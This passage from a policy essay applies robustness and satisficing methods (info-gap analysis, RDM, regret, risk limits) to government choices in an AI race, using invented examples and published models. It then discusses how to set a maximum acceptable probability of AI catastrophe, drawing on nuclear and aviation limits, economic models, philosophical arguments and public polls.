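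Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute floor for this reason. Their example is a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable. People would still call it a catastrophe if they learned that nothing could have prevented it, so whether an outcome is catastrophic does not seem to depend on what else was possible.

The RAND authors defend regret because, they argue, today's decision makers want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight. This is reasonable when overspending is the main worry. McPhail and colleagues recommend using a threshold for a requirement, such as keeping a city supplied with water, and regret when the aim is to avoid expensive infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary. An AI race involves both concerns, since a government may want to set a firm limit on catastrophe and also avoid giving up a lead for no benefit.

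Like info-gap analysis, counting against an absolute floor also ignores how far a policy misses it. If one policy has a 60% chance of catastrophe in some future and another has a 90% chance, both miss a 1% limit, but a regret limit of 5 points would separate them. An analyst could use the absolute floor to decide which results are acceptable and then report regret for the futures in which every policy fails.

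Judging policies by regret instead of expected outcomes can change which one is chosen, even without counting acceptable futures. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares a planner who maximizes expected outcomes with one who is averse to regret. The regret-averse planner cuts emissions faster, because uncertainty about economic development and climate damage makes weak climate policy the more dangerous mistake.

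### The equal-probability objection

Counting futures seems to bring back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid, because the share of futures in which a policy meets the floor is also its probability of meeting the floor if every future is equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had a similar measure, which scored an initial decision by the share of acceptable long-term plans it left open. In 1972 they pointed out that it was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each acceptable one at 1 and every other at 0.

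This is awkward for RDM, whose developers reject the use of a single set of probabilities under deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad nevertheless see why counting is attractive. They use a common philosophical picture that treats an uncertain person's beliefs as a committee, with each member holding one of the sets of probabilities that the evidence allows. A rule that ranks options only by their lowest expected value lets the most pessimistic member decide. Another rule permits any option that at least one member considers best, however many others think it disastrous. Robust satisficing takes the whole committee into account, but to say that "more" members support a policy, someone has to decide how much each member counts.

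If those weights are themselves probabilities, the committee is equivalent to a single person, as the statistician Leonard Savage argued. In the invented choice between racing and pausing, suppose every value of p from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be the right one. The overall probability that control is hard is then 50%. A person who believes that can use the ordinary expected-value formula, which gives 5 for racing and 6 for pausing, and doesn't need a special rule.

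Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply. Weights on a set of possibilities are probabilities only if exactly one of them is true. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that weak evidence justifies only a range of probabilities, and that no single probability in the range is correct. On that view, the share of the committee that supports a policy measures the breadth of its support and is not a probability.

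Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this reply will persuade people, and they raise two difficulties with it. First, RDM researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a correct set. Second, most RDM studies count futures, not sets of probabilities, and exactly one future will happen. The reply does not cover that case, where they find the objection "harder to evade".

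The objection has practical consequences too, because there is often more than one way to spread futures evenly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe under some policy could be from 0.1% to 10%, and the limit is 1%. If the analyst spaces the futures evenly in percentage points, about 9% of them meet the limit. If the analyst puts as many futures between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, which is natural when experts disagree by factors of ten, half of them meet it. The choice of range also affects the scores. In the earlier example with values from 0 to 100, an analyst who considered only values from 15 to 30 plausible would score policy A at 100% and policy B at 87%, and recommend policy A after all.

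Rankings may depend less on the choice of futures than robustness scores do. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the Lake Problem, a standard hypothetical case in which a town decides each year how much pollution to release into a lake. The study varied the number of futures and how they were spread over five uncertain inputs. This had a large effect on the scores but a fairly small effect on how the pollution plans ranked. The Lake Problem is only one simple model, however, and the paper also cites an airport-planning study in which the ranking did change. A fixed plan did better than an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand, and worse over a wide range.

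RDM analysts can avoid much of the problem by reporting more than the share. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was preferable for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy in which learning and scale matter a great deal. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or high. An official could find their own estimates on the map, and two officials who disagreed could see whether their disagreement changed which policy was preferable.

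### Futures as voters

Mogensen and Thorstad also use voting theory to explain why anyone should count the cases where a policy is good enough instead of those where it is best. If each set of probabilities is a voter, the domain criterion is a plurality election, in which everyone votes for their favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable.

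The domain criterion is vulnerable to vote-splitting, as plurality elections are. In the invented choice between racing and a pause with light inspections, the pause was best for 60% of the values of p and racing for 40%. Suppose there is a third option, a pause with strict inspections, worth 5.3 if control is easy and 6.3 if it is hard. Racing is still best for 40% of the values of p, but each version of the pause is now best for only 30%. The criterion therefore recommends racing, although racing is no better than before and is still worse than a pause for 60% of the values.

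With approval voting and a floor of 5, racing is acceptable for half of the values of p and both pauses are acceptable for all of them. The strict pause takes no votes from the light one. Mogensen and Thorstad think that protection from vote-splitting matters even more here than in real elections, because an analyst can divide any policy into as many versions as they like. They add that satisficing does not have to settle every choice. The two pauses tie, and a decision maker can choose between them on other grounds.

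This advantage depends on a fixed floor. If voters approve of options with low regret, a new option can change how they judge the old ones. In the table above, suppose option Z did not exist and the limit on regret was 2. Y would then be the best available option in future 3, and X and Y would each pass in two futures. Adding Z raises Y's regret in future 3 from 0 to 7, so X moves ahead even though neither X nor Y has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a reason to reject the usual RDM definition of "good enough", and they give it much more weight than the wish to avoid looking foolish.

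The analogy does not determine where the floor should be. In a real approval election, each voter decides which candidates are acceptable. A set of probabilities has no preferences, so the decision maker has to set the floor for every voter. Mogensen and Thorstad's argument requires only that the floor stay the same when the list of options changes.

At a floor of 6.2, for example, racing is acceptable for 38% of the values of p, the strict pause for 10% and the light pause for none, so approval voting would recommend racing. McPhail and colleagues write that a very demanding threshold makes this kind of measure highly risk-averse. In this example, it favors the riskier policy, because a gamble sometimes reaches the high floor but a cautious policy that always gives a decent result never does.

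Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that even if approval voting is better than plurality voting, it may not be the best system. Other voting methods avoid thresholds, and one of them might be a better model for decisions under deep uncertainty. They regard this as the most serious obstacle to combining robustness with satisficing.

### Both methods on the same climate problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap analysis and RDM to the same choice between greenhouse-gas emissions paths. In the study, the climate could change abruptly once emissions passed an unknown threshold, which decision makers could learn more about over time. This resembles the problem of AI catastrophe in some ways, although the study included no rival whose behaviour depended on the chosen policy.

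Sniedovich, whose criticism of info-gap analysis extends to this study, describes more of its design, drawing on a 2011 draft. The researchers compared four strategies in 2,662 futures, using a modified version of DICE-07, a model of the climate and the economy. An earlier version of *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) had described the modification. The modified model included the possibility that a major Atlantic Ocean circulation would collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide rose above an uncertain level.

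The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues identify three differences between the methods: the order of the analysis, how they treat gains and losses, and how they handle imprecise information about probabilities. For example, info-gap analysis can examine possible windfalls separately from failures, whereas regret counts a missed gain the same way as a loss. The draft also stated that neither method strictly ranks the options, and that both summarize trade-offs to help decision makers judge for themselves.

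Sniedovich considers that statement a misrepresentation, since Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust option. A more practical complaint is that the researchers had only four strategies and 2,662 futures and could have checked every combination, so it is unclear why they needed a method that searches outwards from an estimate. That is a fair point about small problems, and when counting over all the futures takes little computation, an info-gap result should at least come with that count. Sniedovich also objected that the draft did not explain how the results were scored, which made them impossible to check.

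The choice of method can affect the advice, even though different methods gave similar advice in one study. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Roach and co-authors of info-gap analysis with the share of acceptable futures, which found that the choice could greatly affect the trade-offs facing decision makers. They also report that *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), by Herman and co-authors, compared two measures based on regret with two based on thresholds and found that the choice could significantly change the preferred option, although the two regret measures tended to agree.

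Some analysts prefer not to set a threshold. Jan Kwakkel and co-authors compared five robustness measures in a 2016 study that McPhail and colleagues cite. They left out measures that count acceptable futures, partly because a threshold set by the user adds a new source of uncertainty to the analysis. They used statistical measures instead, most of which combine a policy's average result with how much its results vary, and tested them on plans to cut Europe's carbon emissions. No single measure was best for every purpose, and they advised analysts to use several.

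The concern about thresholds is justified, but statistical measures also involve value judgments. An average over the simulated futures gives them all equal weight, so the equal-probability objection applies again. Anyone using a measure that rewards consistency also has to decide how much consistency is worth, since a policy with a 10% chance of catastrophe in every future is perfectly consistent. An explicit limit of 1% would at least rule that policy out, and officials who disagreed with the limit could debate a specific number.

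## A worked example: moving the floor changes the recommended policy

Suppose a government in an AI race is choosing between negotiating a slowdown with its rival, slowing its own companies without a deal (unilateral pacing), and racing. Its analysts give each policy a best estimate of the probability of catastrophe and a rough guess at how far off that estimate could be (the error scale). All the numbers are invented until the discussion of published models.

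| Policy | Estimated probability of catastrophe | Error scale |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated slowdown | 4% | 6 points |
| Unilateral pacing | 7% | 3 points |
| Racing | 12% | 2 points |

The slowdown has the lowest estimated danger, but that estimate is the least reliable because it depends so much on whether the rival cheats. The analysts consider racing the most dangerous policy and are fairly sure how dangerous it is.

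### A limit on risk alone

If the government sets a risk limit of C, the info-gap robustness of each policy is (C − estimate) ÷ error scale, or zero if that is negative. A robustness of 2 means the true risk could be two error scales above the estimate without exceeding the limit.

| Risk limit | Slowdown | Pacing | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
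| 15% | 1.83 | 2.67 | 1.50 |
| 22% | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 30% | 4.33 | 7.67 | 9.00 |

If the limit is 4% or lower, no policy has any robustness. The slowdown is the most robust policy for limits between 4% and 10%, pacing for limits between 10% and 22%, and racing for limits above 22%. The government can therefore get any of the three recommendations from the same estimates by changing its limit.

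As with the central bank's two policies, a looser limit favours the policies that are less sensitive to error. At a limit of 8%, the slowdown has 4 points of room and pacing has only 1, so the slowdown is more likely to stay within it, even though its estimate is unreliable. At 15%, the slowdown has 11 points of room and pacing has 8, but pacing is now more likely to stay within the limit because its estimate is less likely to be off by 8 points than the slowdown's is to be off by 11.

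The policies are nearly tied close to a crossing point. At 9% the slowdown leads pacing by 0.83 to 0.67, and at 11% pacing leads by 1.33 to 1.17. A government that raised its limit from 9% to 11% would give up a deal with its rival and act alone because of a difference that is small compared with the guesswork in the inputs.

### Adding a required lead

The government may also want to stay ahead of its rival by at least G months. The analysts expect the slowdown to leave a lead of 3 months, with an error scale of 3. They expect pacing to leave 5 months, with an error scale of 2, and racing to leave 9 months, with an error scale of 1.5. Robustness on this requirement is (estimated lead − G) ÷ error scale, or zero if that is negative.

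A policy has to meet both requirements, so its overall robustness is the smaller of the two values. Ben-Haim uses the same rule when an outcome has to stay between an upper and a lower limit.

| Risk limit (C) | Required lead (G) | Slowdown | Pacing | Racing | Selected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 months | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | Slowdown |
| 15% | 0 months | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | Pacing |
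| 15% | 4 months | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | Racing |
| 8% | 4 months | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | Pacing |
| 5% | 4 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the second and third rows, the government has the same tolerance for catastrophe, but requiring a four-month lead changes the recommended policy from pacing to racing, which has the highest estimated risk. With a 15% risk limit, the policy changes at a required lead of 2 months. An official who wanted to race could argue for a slightly longer lead rather than defend a higher risk of catastrophe.

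Even a required lead of zero, which only means not falling behind, caps the slowdown's robustness at 1 and pacing's at 2.5, however high the risk limit is. Racing then becomes the most robust policy above a risk limit of 17%, compared with 22% when no lead is required. With a required lead of 4 months, racing is the most robust above 13%.

No policy passes in the last row, even if every estimate is correct. The slowdown could meet a 5% risk limit if the government accepted a lead of less than 3 months, and pacing could provide the 4-month lead if the government accepted a risk above 7%. Otherwise the government needs a new policy. An expected-value calculation would still have recommended one of the three, without showing that none meets both requirements.

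Taking the smaller value also assumes that an error of 3 percentage points in pacing's risk is equivalent to an error of 2 months in its lead, since each is one error scale. If the analysts were much surer of the lead than of the risk, they would need to shrink the error scales for the lead, which might change the result in the third row. For example, with an error scale of 0.5 months instead of 2, pacing would have a robustness of 2 in that row and would beat racing.

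### Counting race structures

The analysts could estimate each policy's risk in several race structures and count the structures in which it meets the limit, instead of starting from a best estimate. Suppose they use five structures, splitting the lopsided race into one where their country is ahead and one where it is behind.

| Race structure | Slowdown | Pacing | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 2% | 6% | 11% |
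| Lopsided race, country ahead | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Lopsided race, country behind | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 14% | 9% | 13% |
| Hidden race | 18% | 11% | 14% |

The median for each policy is the best estimate used earlier. The slowdown works very well in the first three structures and badly in the last two, where the rival has a reason to cheat or can do so unseen. These are the numbers of structures in which each policy meets the limit:

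| Risk limit | Slowdown | Pacing | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 14% | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The slowdown leads at a 5% limit, as in the info-gap analysis, and pacing leads at 10%, where the two tied in that analysis. At 14%, pacing and racing both pass in every structure, although pacing always has the lower risk. An official choosing between them would then race to get the longer lead or pace to keep the risk lower. When the limit is very loose, the choice of policy therefore depends on the tie-breaker, which may get much less attention than the limit.

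The ranking of policies usually depends on how much weight each structure gets, but not in this example. At a 10% limit, pacing passes in every structure where the slowdown passes, and also in the prisoner's dilemma, so no set of weights could put the slowdown ahead. At each of the other limits, one policy likewise passes everywhere the other does, so changing the weights could not reverse the ranking. Analysts can easily check for this pattern, and when they find it, officials who disagree about which structure is most likely can still agree on the ranking.

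A pilot study of how governments could prepare for AI crises found that a stricter floor had a similar effect. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated governments' emergency capabilities against scenarios involving loss of control of AI, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. They then counted the scenarios in which each capability met a set of minimum ratings, weighting all scenarios equally. When a capability only had to help without causing serious side effects, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest, as they did under most of the other rules.

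When a capability had to be decisive, however, mobilizing institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios. Containing the deployment of an AI system rose to first place, with 32%. Coordination often helps but rarely stops a crisis by itself, which containment can do even though it is needed less often. The researchers treat the ranking as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

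### The error scales are as disputable as the floor

The info-gap analysis recommended racing when the limit was above 22%, even though pacing has a lower risk in all five structures. Pacing also has 5 percentage points more room below the limit than racing does, at every limit. Racing ranks higher above 22% only because the analysts gave it a smaller error scale.

If racing's error scale were 6, the same as the slowdown's, its robustness would be (C − 12) ÷ 6. The slowdown's is (C − 4) ÷ 6, which is always larger when the limit is above 4%, so racing would never win on risk alone. A much smaller change has nearly as much effect:

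| Racing's error scale | Racing is the most robust policy above |
|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 17% |
| 2 points | 22% |
| 2.5 points | 37% |
| 3 points or more | No limit |

Both sides could defend their choice of scale. Supporters of racing could say that companies are already racing, so estimating its risk does not depend on untested treaties or inspections. Opponents could say that racing produces unfamiliar systems soonest and leaves the least time to test them, so its risk should be the hardest to estimate. The opponents seem to have the better argument, because experience with today's systems is weak evidence about much more capable ones. But there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check either scale against.

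The slowdown's error scale matters just as much. If inspections were good enough to halve it to 3, the slowdown would be more robust than pacing at every limit above 4%. At a 15% limit, its robustness would be 3.67, compared with 2.67 for pacing. An official who favours the slowdown could argue for a limit below 10%, or accept 15% and argue that inspections work. Either argument would change the recommendation, though the second sounds technical.

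The method for combining errors also affects the scale. Suppose the slowdown's 6 points consist of 4 for cheating and 2 for the difficulty of controlling AI, and the other policies have only one source of error each. Ben-Haim describes two common ways to build the sets of possible values. If every source of error can be at its worst at once, the scales add up to 6. If the sources share a single overall limit on error, the combined scale in the simplest case is the square root of 4² + 2², or about 4.5. With the same estimates, pacing would then overtake the slowdown at about 13% instead of 10%.

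Analysts can't reliably avoid such choices by using the spread of expert forecasts as the error scale, because forecasters who agree can all be wrong, particularly if they are repeating the same published estimates, as Kauk suspects the language models were. Giving every policy the same error scale is no more neutral, because the policy with the lowest estimate then wins at every limit that any policy can meet. Analysts would do better to publish the error scale at which the recommendation changes, along with the risk limit at which it changes, so that officials can see which disagreement matters.

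### Published models with explicit floors

Most published models of AI races do not set an acceptable limit. For example, Roussel and colleagues derive their thresholds from the states' payoffs and do not ask whether the 15% risk of racing is acceptable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) likewise compares three racing companies with a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. In that model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% under racing, 53.6% if every company must use a quarter of its computing power for safety, and 4.1% under the common rule.

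Readers can still apply their own limit to such results. Of these three options, only the common rule meets a limit anywhere from 4.1% to just under 53.6%. An official who tolerates 5% and one who tolerates 50% would both accept only the common rule, so they wouldn't need to settle their disagreement before choosing a policy.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, another paper by the Texas A&M economist Gan (2026), comes closest to the invented example because it tests policies against two explicit limits. It follows an AI developer from the point where AI automates software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements, and Gan takes them from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures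 Project, a forecasting group.

The first limit is that the monthly hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already, may never exceed 0.0492, or roughly a 5% chance a month. The second is that no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Whether a policy can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

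Gan calculates how productive safety research has to be. Without any, the final AI system would have a hazard about 57 times the limit, so research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. At the estimated productivity, with all computing power going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so safety research must be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as estimated. Below that, no policy can meet both limits.

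The paper then tests a policy called learn-then-replay. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Available computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half. If the rest goes to safety research, the policy meets both limits as long as productivity is at least 0.69 times the estimate. If safety research gets only its usual 5% after the first year, productivity has to be at least 1.08 times the estimate.

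In info-gap terms, the first version tolerates a 31% shortfall in productivity, and the second has no robustness because it fails even if the estimate is right. No policy could tolerate a shortfall of more than 43%. If the rival were so close that the developer could delay by only six months, Gan's formula would give a minimum productivity of 0.72, which would lower that limit to 28%.

Under the more robust version, customers get no service until development ends at month 30, and they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, compared with 4.7% under the other version. A government that also capped that loss at 10% would have to reject the more robust version.

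Gan also shows that changing the risk limit changes the recommended date of a pause. In one variant of the model, safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves, but half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete. The best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2 with a monthly hazard limit of 0.30, and month 13.5 with a stricter limit of 0.15. The pause should start later under the stricter limit because research done too early would not protect the final, most dangerous systems well enough. At the original limit of 0.0492, no starting date works.

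This model warrants caution because its risk limit does not represent anyone's view of how much risk is acceptable. Gan set the limit so that one way of enforcing it would use up exactly the year of permitted delay. The model also leaves out the rival, except as the reason for the deadline.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival that keeps developing AI at full speed. The paper compares ten policies for the leading country and reports the global probability of catastrophe for each. It also reports the shortest time the rival would need, at any point along the way, to catch up if the leader stopped. In one exercise, Gan looks for the safest pace that keeps the leader ahead, which is an explicit floor on the lead, but the paper sets no limit on risk. Different floors on the catch-up time select different policies:

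| Required catch-up time | Policy with the lowest risk | Global probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None, if the leader stays ahead | 12-month pause with safety research | 29% |
| Up to 4.5 months | 5% of computing power for development, 25% for safety | 41% |
| More than 4.5 and up to 9.9 months | Full-speed development, with 25% for safety | 57% |
| More than 9.9 months | None | – |

As in the invented example, requiring a larger lead means accepting more risk. But these probabilities assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the final level of AI. If the rival's development remains dangerous until it also reaches that level, the three policies carry risks of 94%, 86% and 99%. A government that accepts a risk of at most 50% could choose either of the first two policies under the first assumption, but none of the ten under the second.

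The paper also shows why a limit has to specify whose risk it covers. When Gan ignores the rival, a monthly risk ceiling reduces the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the rival is racing, the same ceiling raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up with systems that are just as powerful and less safe.

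Gan applies another kind of limit to an agreement in which both countries pause and monitor each other. At the start of the pause in the paper's example, monitoring that would detect 32% of secret breakouts in time is enough to discourage cheating, because a country that is caught loses most of what it hoped to gain. If the rival did cheat, it would succeed 68% of the time. A government might want that chance to be lower, but better monitoring costs more, and each country will pay only as much as it gains from the agreement. By Gan's formulas, even the best monitoring that both would pay for lets 51% of breakouts succeed. A government that only wants to deter cheating can therefore sign the agreement, while one that insists on stopping at least half of all breakouts cannot.

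## Choosing a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe

The government in the invented example could get any of three recommendations by changing its risk limit, so it needs a good reason for the limit it picks. Expert estimates of how dangerous AI is will not provide that reason. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), Hubinger considered the current risk low and was warning about a future without proper safeguards.

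Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of risk, and forecasting cannot determine how much risk is tolerable. Two people who both believe the estimate could disagree about whether to go ahead, like the two advisers in the opening example. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the discussion, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives", which someone could say whether they estimated the risk at 10% or 1%.

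In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made the first full case for setting explicit limits on the risk from AI. They use "risk threshold" to mean the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity, and they found no AI company that clearly had one. Among regulators of other dangerous technologies, they found that a few had set thresholds by weighing costs against benefits and some by looking at the risks people already run, but most seem to have copied another industry or country.

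### Limits borrowed from other industries

Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to 1 in a billion per hour of flight.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals, a nearby resident's risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, a limit of about 1 in 2 million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core.

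An annual limit has to be converted before it can be compared with a ten-year forecast. If the probability is p each year, the probability over ten years is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 10p when p is small.

| Limit | Original form | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 0.001% |
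| US nuclear, quick death near a plant | 1 in 2,000,000 a year | 0.0005% |
| US nuclear, core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1% |
| US aviation, catastrophic failure | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight-hour | 0.009% if one aircraft never landed |

Hubinger's estimate is at least 100 times the most permissive of these limits. Even the invented government's strictest limit of 4% would be 40 times too high if it covered a decade.

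These limits concern the death of one person or the failure of one machine, but regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and those vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. British limits on transporting dangerous substances are at the lenient end, and treat 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable.

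Nobody designed these rules for human extinction, and applying them to it gives very different limits. If the annual limit of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1 in 80 billion a year, or 1 in 8 billion over a decade. But each person's risk of dying in an extinction equals the probability of extinction, so an official could instead apply the limit for individual risk and allow 1 in 1,000 over a decade. Both limits come from British lines between tolerable and intolerable risk, and the second is 8 million times the first.

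How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. A 1% limit on AI catastrophe is stricter if it covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control together than if each has its own 1% limit, which would allow a total risk of about 3%.

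AI policy could usefully borrow the structure of the British rules. Between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable level, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Under plain satisficing, a government that has met a 1% limit has no reason to reduce the risk from 0.9% to 0.2%. With a second, lower limit, it would have to make that reduction if it were cheap.

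Borrowed limits also carry over a judgement about benefits. A coal plant could provide the same electricity as a nuclear plant, and American regulators compared the two when they set their goals. If advanced AI could do far more for people than a power station, its supporters can argue for a looser limit.

### Weighing the benefits

The Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much looser in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In the simplest version of the model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a probability δ of extinction each year. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it before stopping for good. If c₀ is consumption today and u is the value people get from consumption, society maximizes

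e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years and the second is how well people live if they do. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ < g / v(c),

where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts this at about 6 for the United States today. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk would therefore be 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. At a risk of 2% a year, society should not start.

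As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so the acceptable risk falls. How fast it falls depends on the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. The table applies Jones's formula with growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year.

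| γ | Highest acceptable annual risk after consumption doubles | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

Someone with a γ of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a γ of 2, they would stop after less than five years. Economists have estimated γ from how people save, invest and insure themselves, and many of their estimates fall between 1 and 3, the full range of the table. But those choices involve ordinary gains and losses, so the estimates may not apply to a 55-fold increase in income.

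Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite. If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption has limited value. Under the table's assumptions, a person should reject a gamble between unlimited consumption and extinction, and keep today's consumption, if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 7 when γ is 2, or 1 in 13 when γ is 3. The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer, because the possible loss of life is then weighed against longer lives as well as higher consumption.

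The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes that trade much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise life expectancy for any probability of killing everyone, p, below 97%, because (1 − p) × 1,400 would be more than 40.

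The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a maximum of 33%. More importantly, the 97% maximum compares building superintelligence only with never building it, and waiting is usually also an option. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so in a simplified version of Bostrom's calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10% risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A government that accepted this reasoning could reject a risk far below 97% because a year of safety research would reduce it enough to justify waiting. Bostrom's models, which include safety progress, often favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

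Bostrom's argument for accepting very high risks counts only people who already exist. His earlier *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which supports accepting almost no risk. The main difference between the two arguments is whether future generations count.

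Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, objects to another choice about who counts. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he warns that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever experiences it. On this view, if AIs could be conscious and far happier than people, a universe full of them could be worth more than one with humans in it. With invented values of 1 for a future with humans and 100 for a future with only happy AIs, even certain human extinction would count as a gain.

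The essay is less convincing about the people involved. Much of its evidence is marriages, a shared house and links to the effective altruism movement, and Hendrycks accepts that possibly none of them favours extinction. But the objection applies to the calculation, whoever performs it. Anyone who publishes a limit based on costs and benefits should state whether the benefits include the wellbeing of AIs, since voters might reject a limit that counted it.

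Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, gives more weight to the wellbeing of those a person is more closely connected to. This would rule out trading humanity for happy AIs, but in a race between countries, a government that gave much less weight to foreigners could justify imposing a large risk on them for the sake of a national lead.

### Asking the public

The people who would bear the risk could choose the limit themselves, but polls about AI rarely ask them to. Franzen reports a September 2026 poll of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, a firm aligned with the Democrats. In it, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Their answers are estimates, like Hubinger's. (A technology think tank has also criticized the firm's AI polling for leading questions.)

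In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. Taken literally, "proven safe" means a maximum acceptable probability of zero, a standard that aircraft would also fail. Most respondents presumably meant something looser, but their answers don't show how much risk they would accept.

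A pollster asking people for a maximum acceptable probability would have to specify the harm, the period and what people would get in return. The question could be, "What is the highest chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 that you would accept if it also doubled living standards?" The answers may not be very stable. James Hammitt and John Graham (1999) reviewed surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to their health, and found that the amounts usually rose much less than proportionally with the size of the reduction. A respondent who chose 1% from a list might have chosen 0.1% from a list of smaller numbers. They might also react differently if told that a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths.

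Inferring a limit from the risks people already accept avoids some of these problems. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so an average American who keeps travelling by road accepts a risk of roughly 0.12% over a decade. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared many such risks and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them with similar benefits. Most of humanity has no say in an AI race, so the road risk should be divided by 1,000, which gives a limit of about one in a million over a decade.

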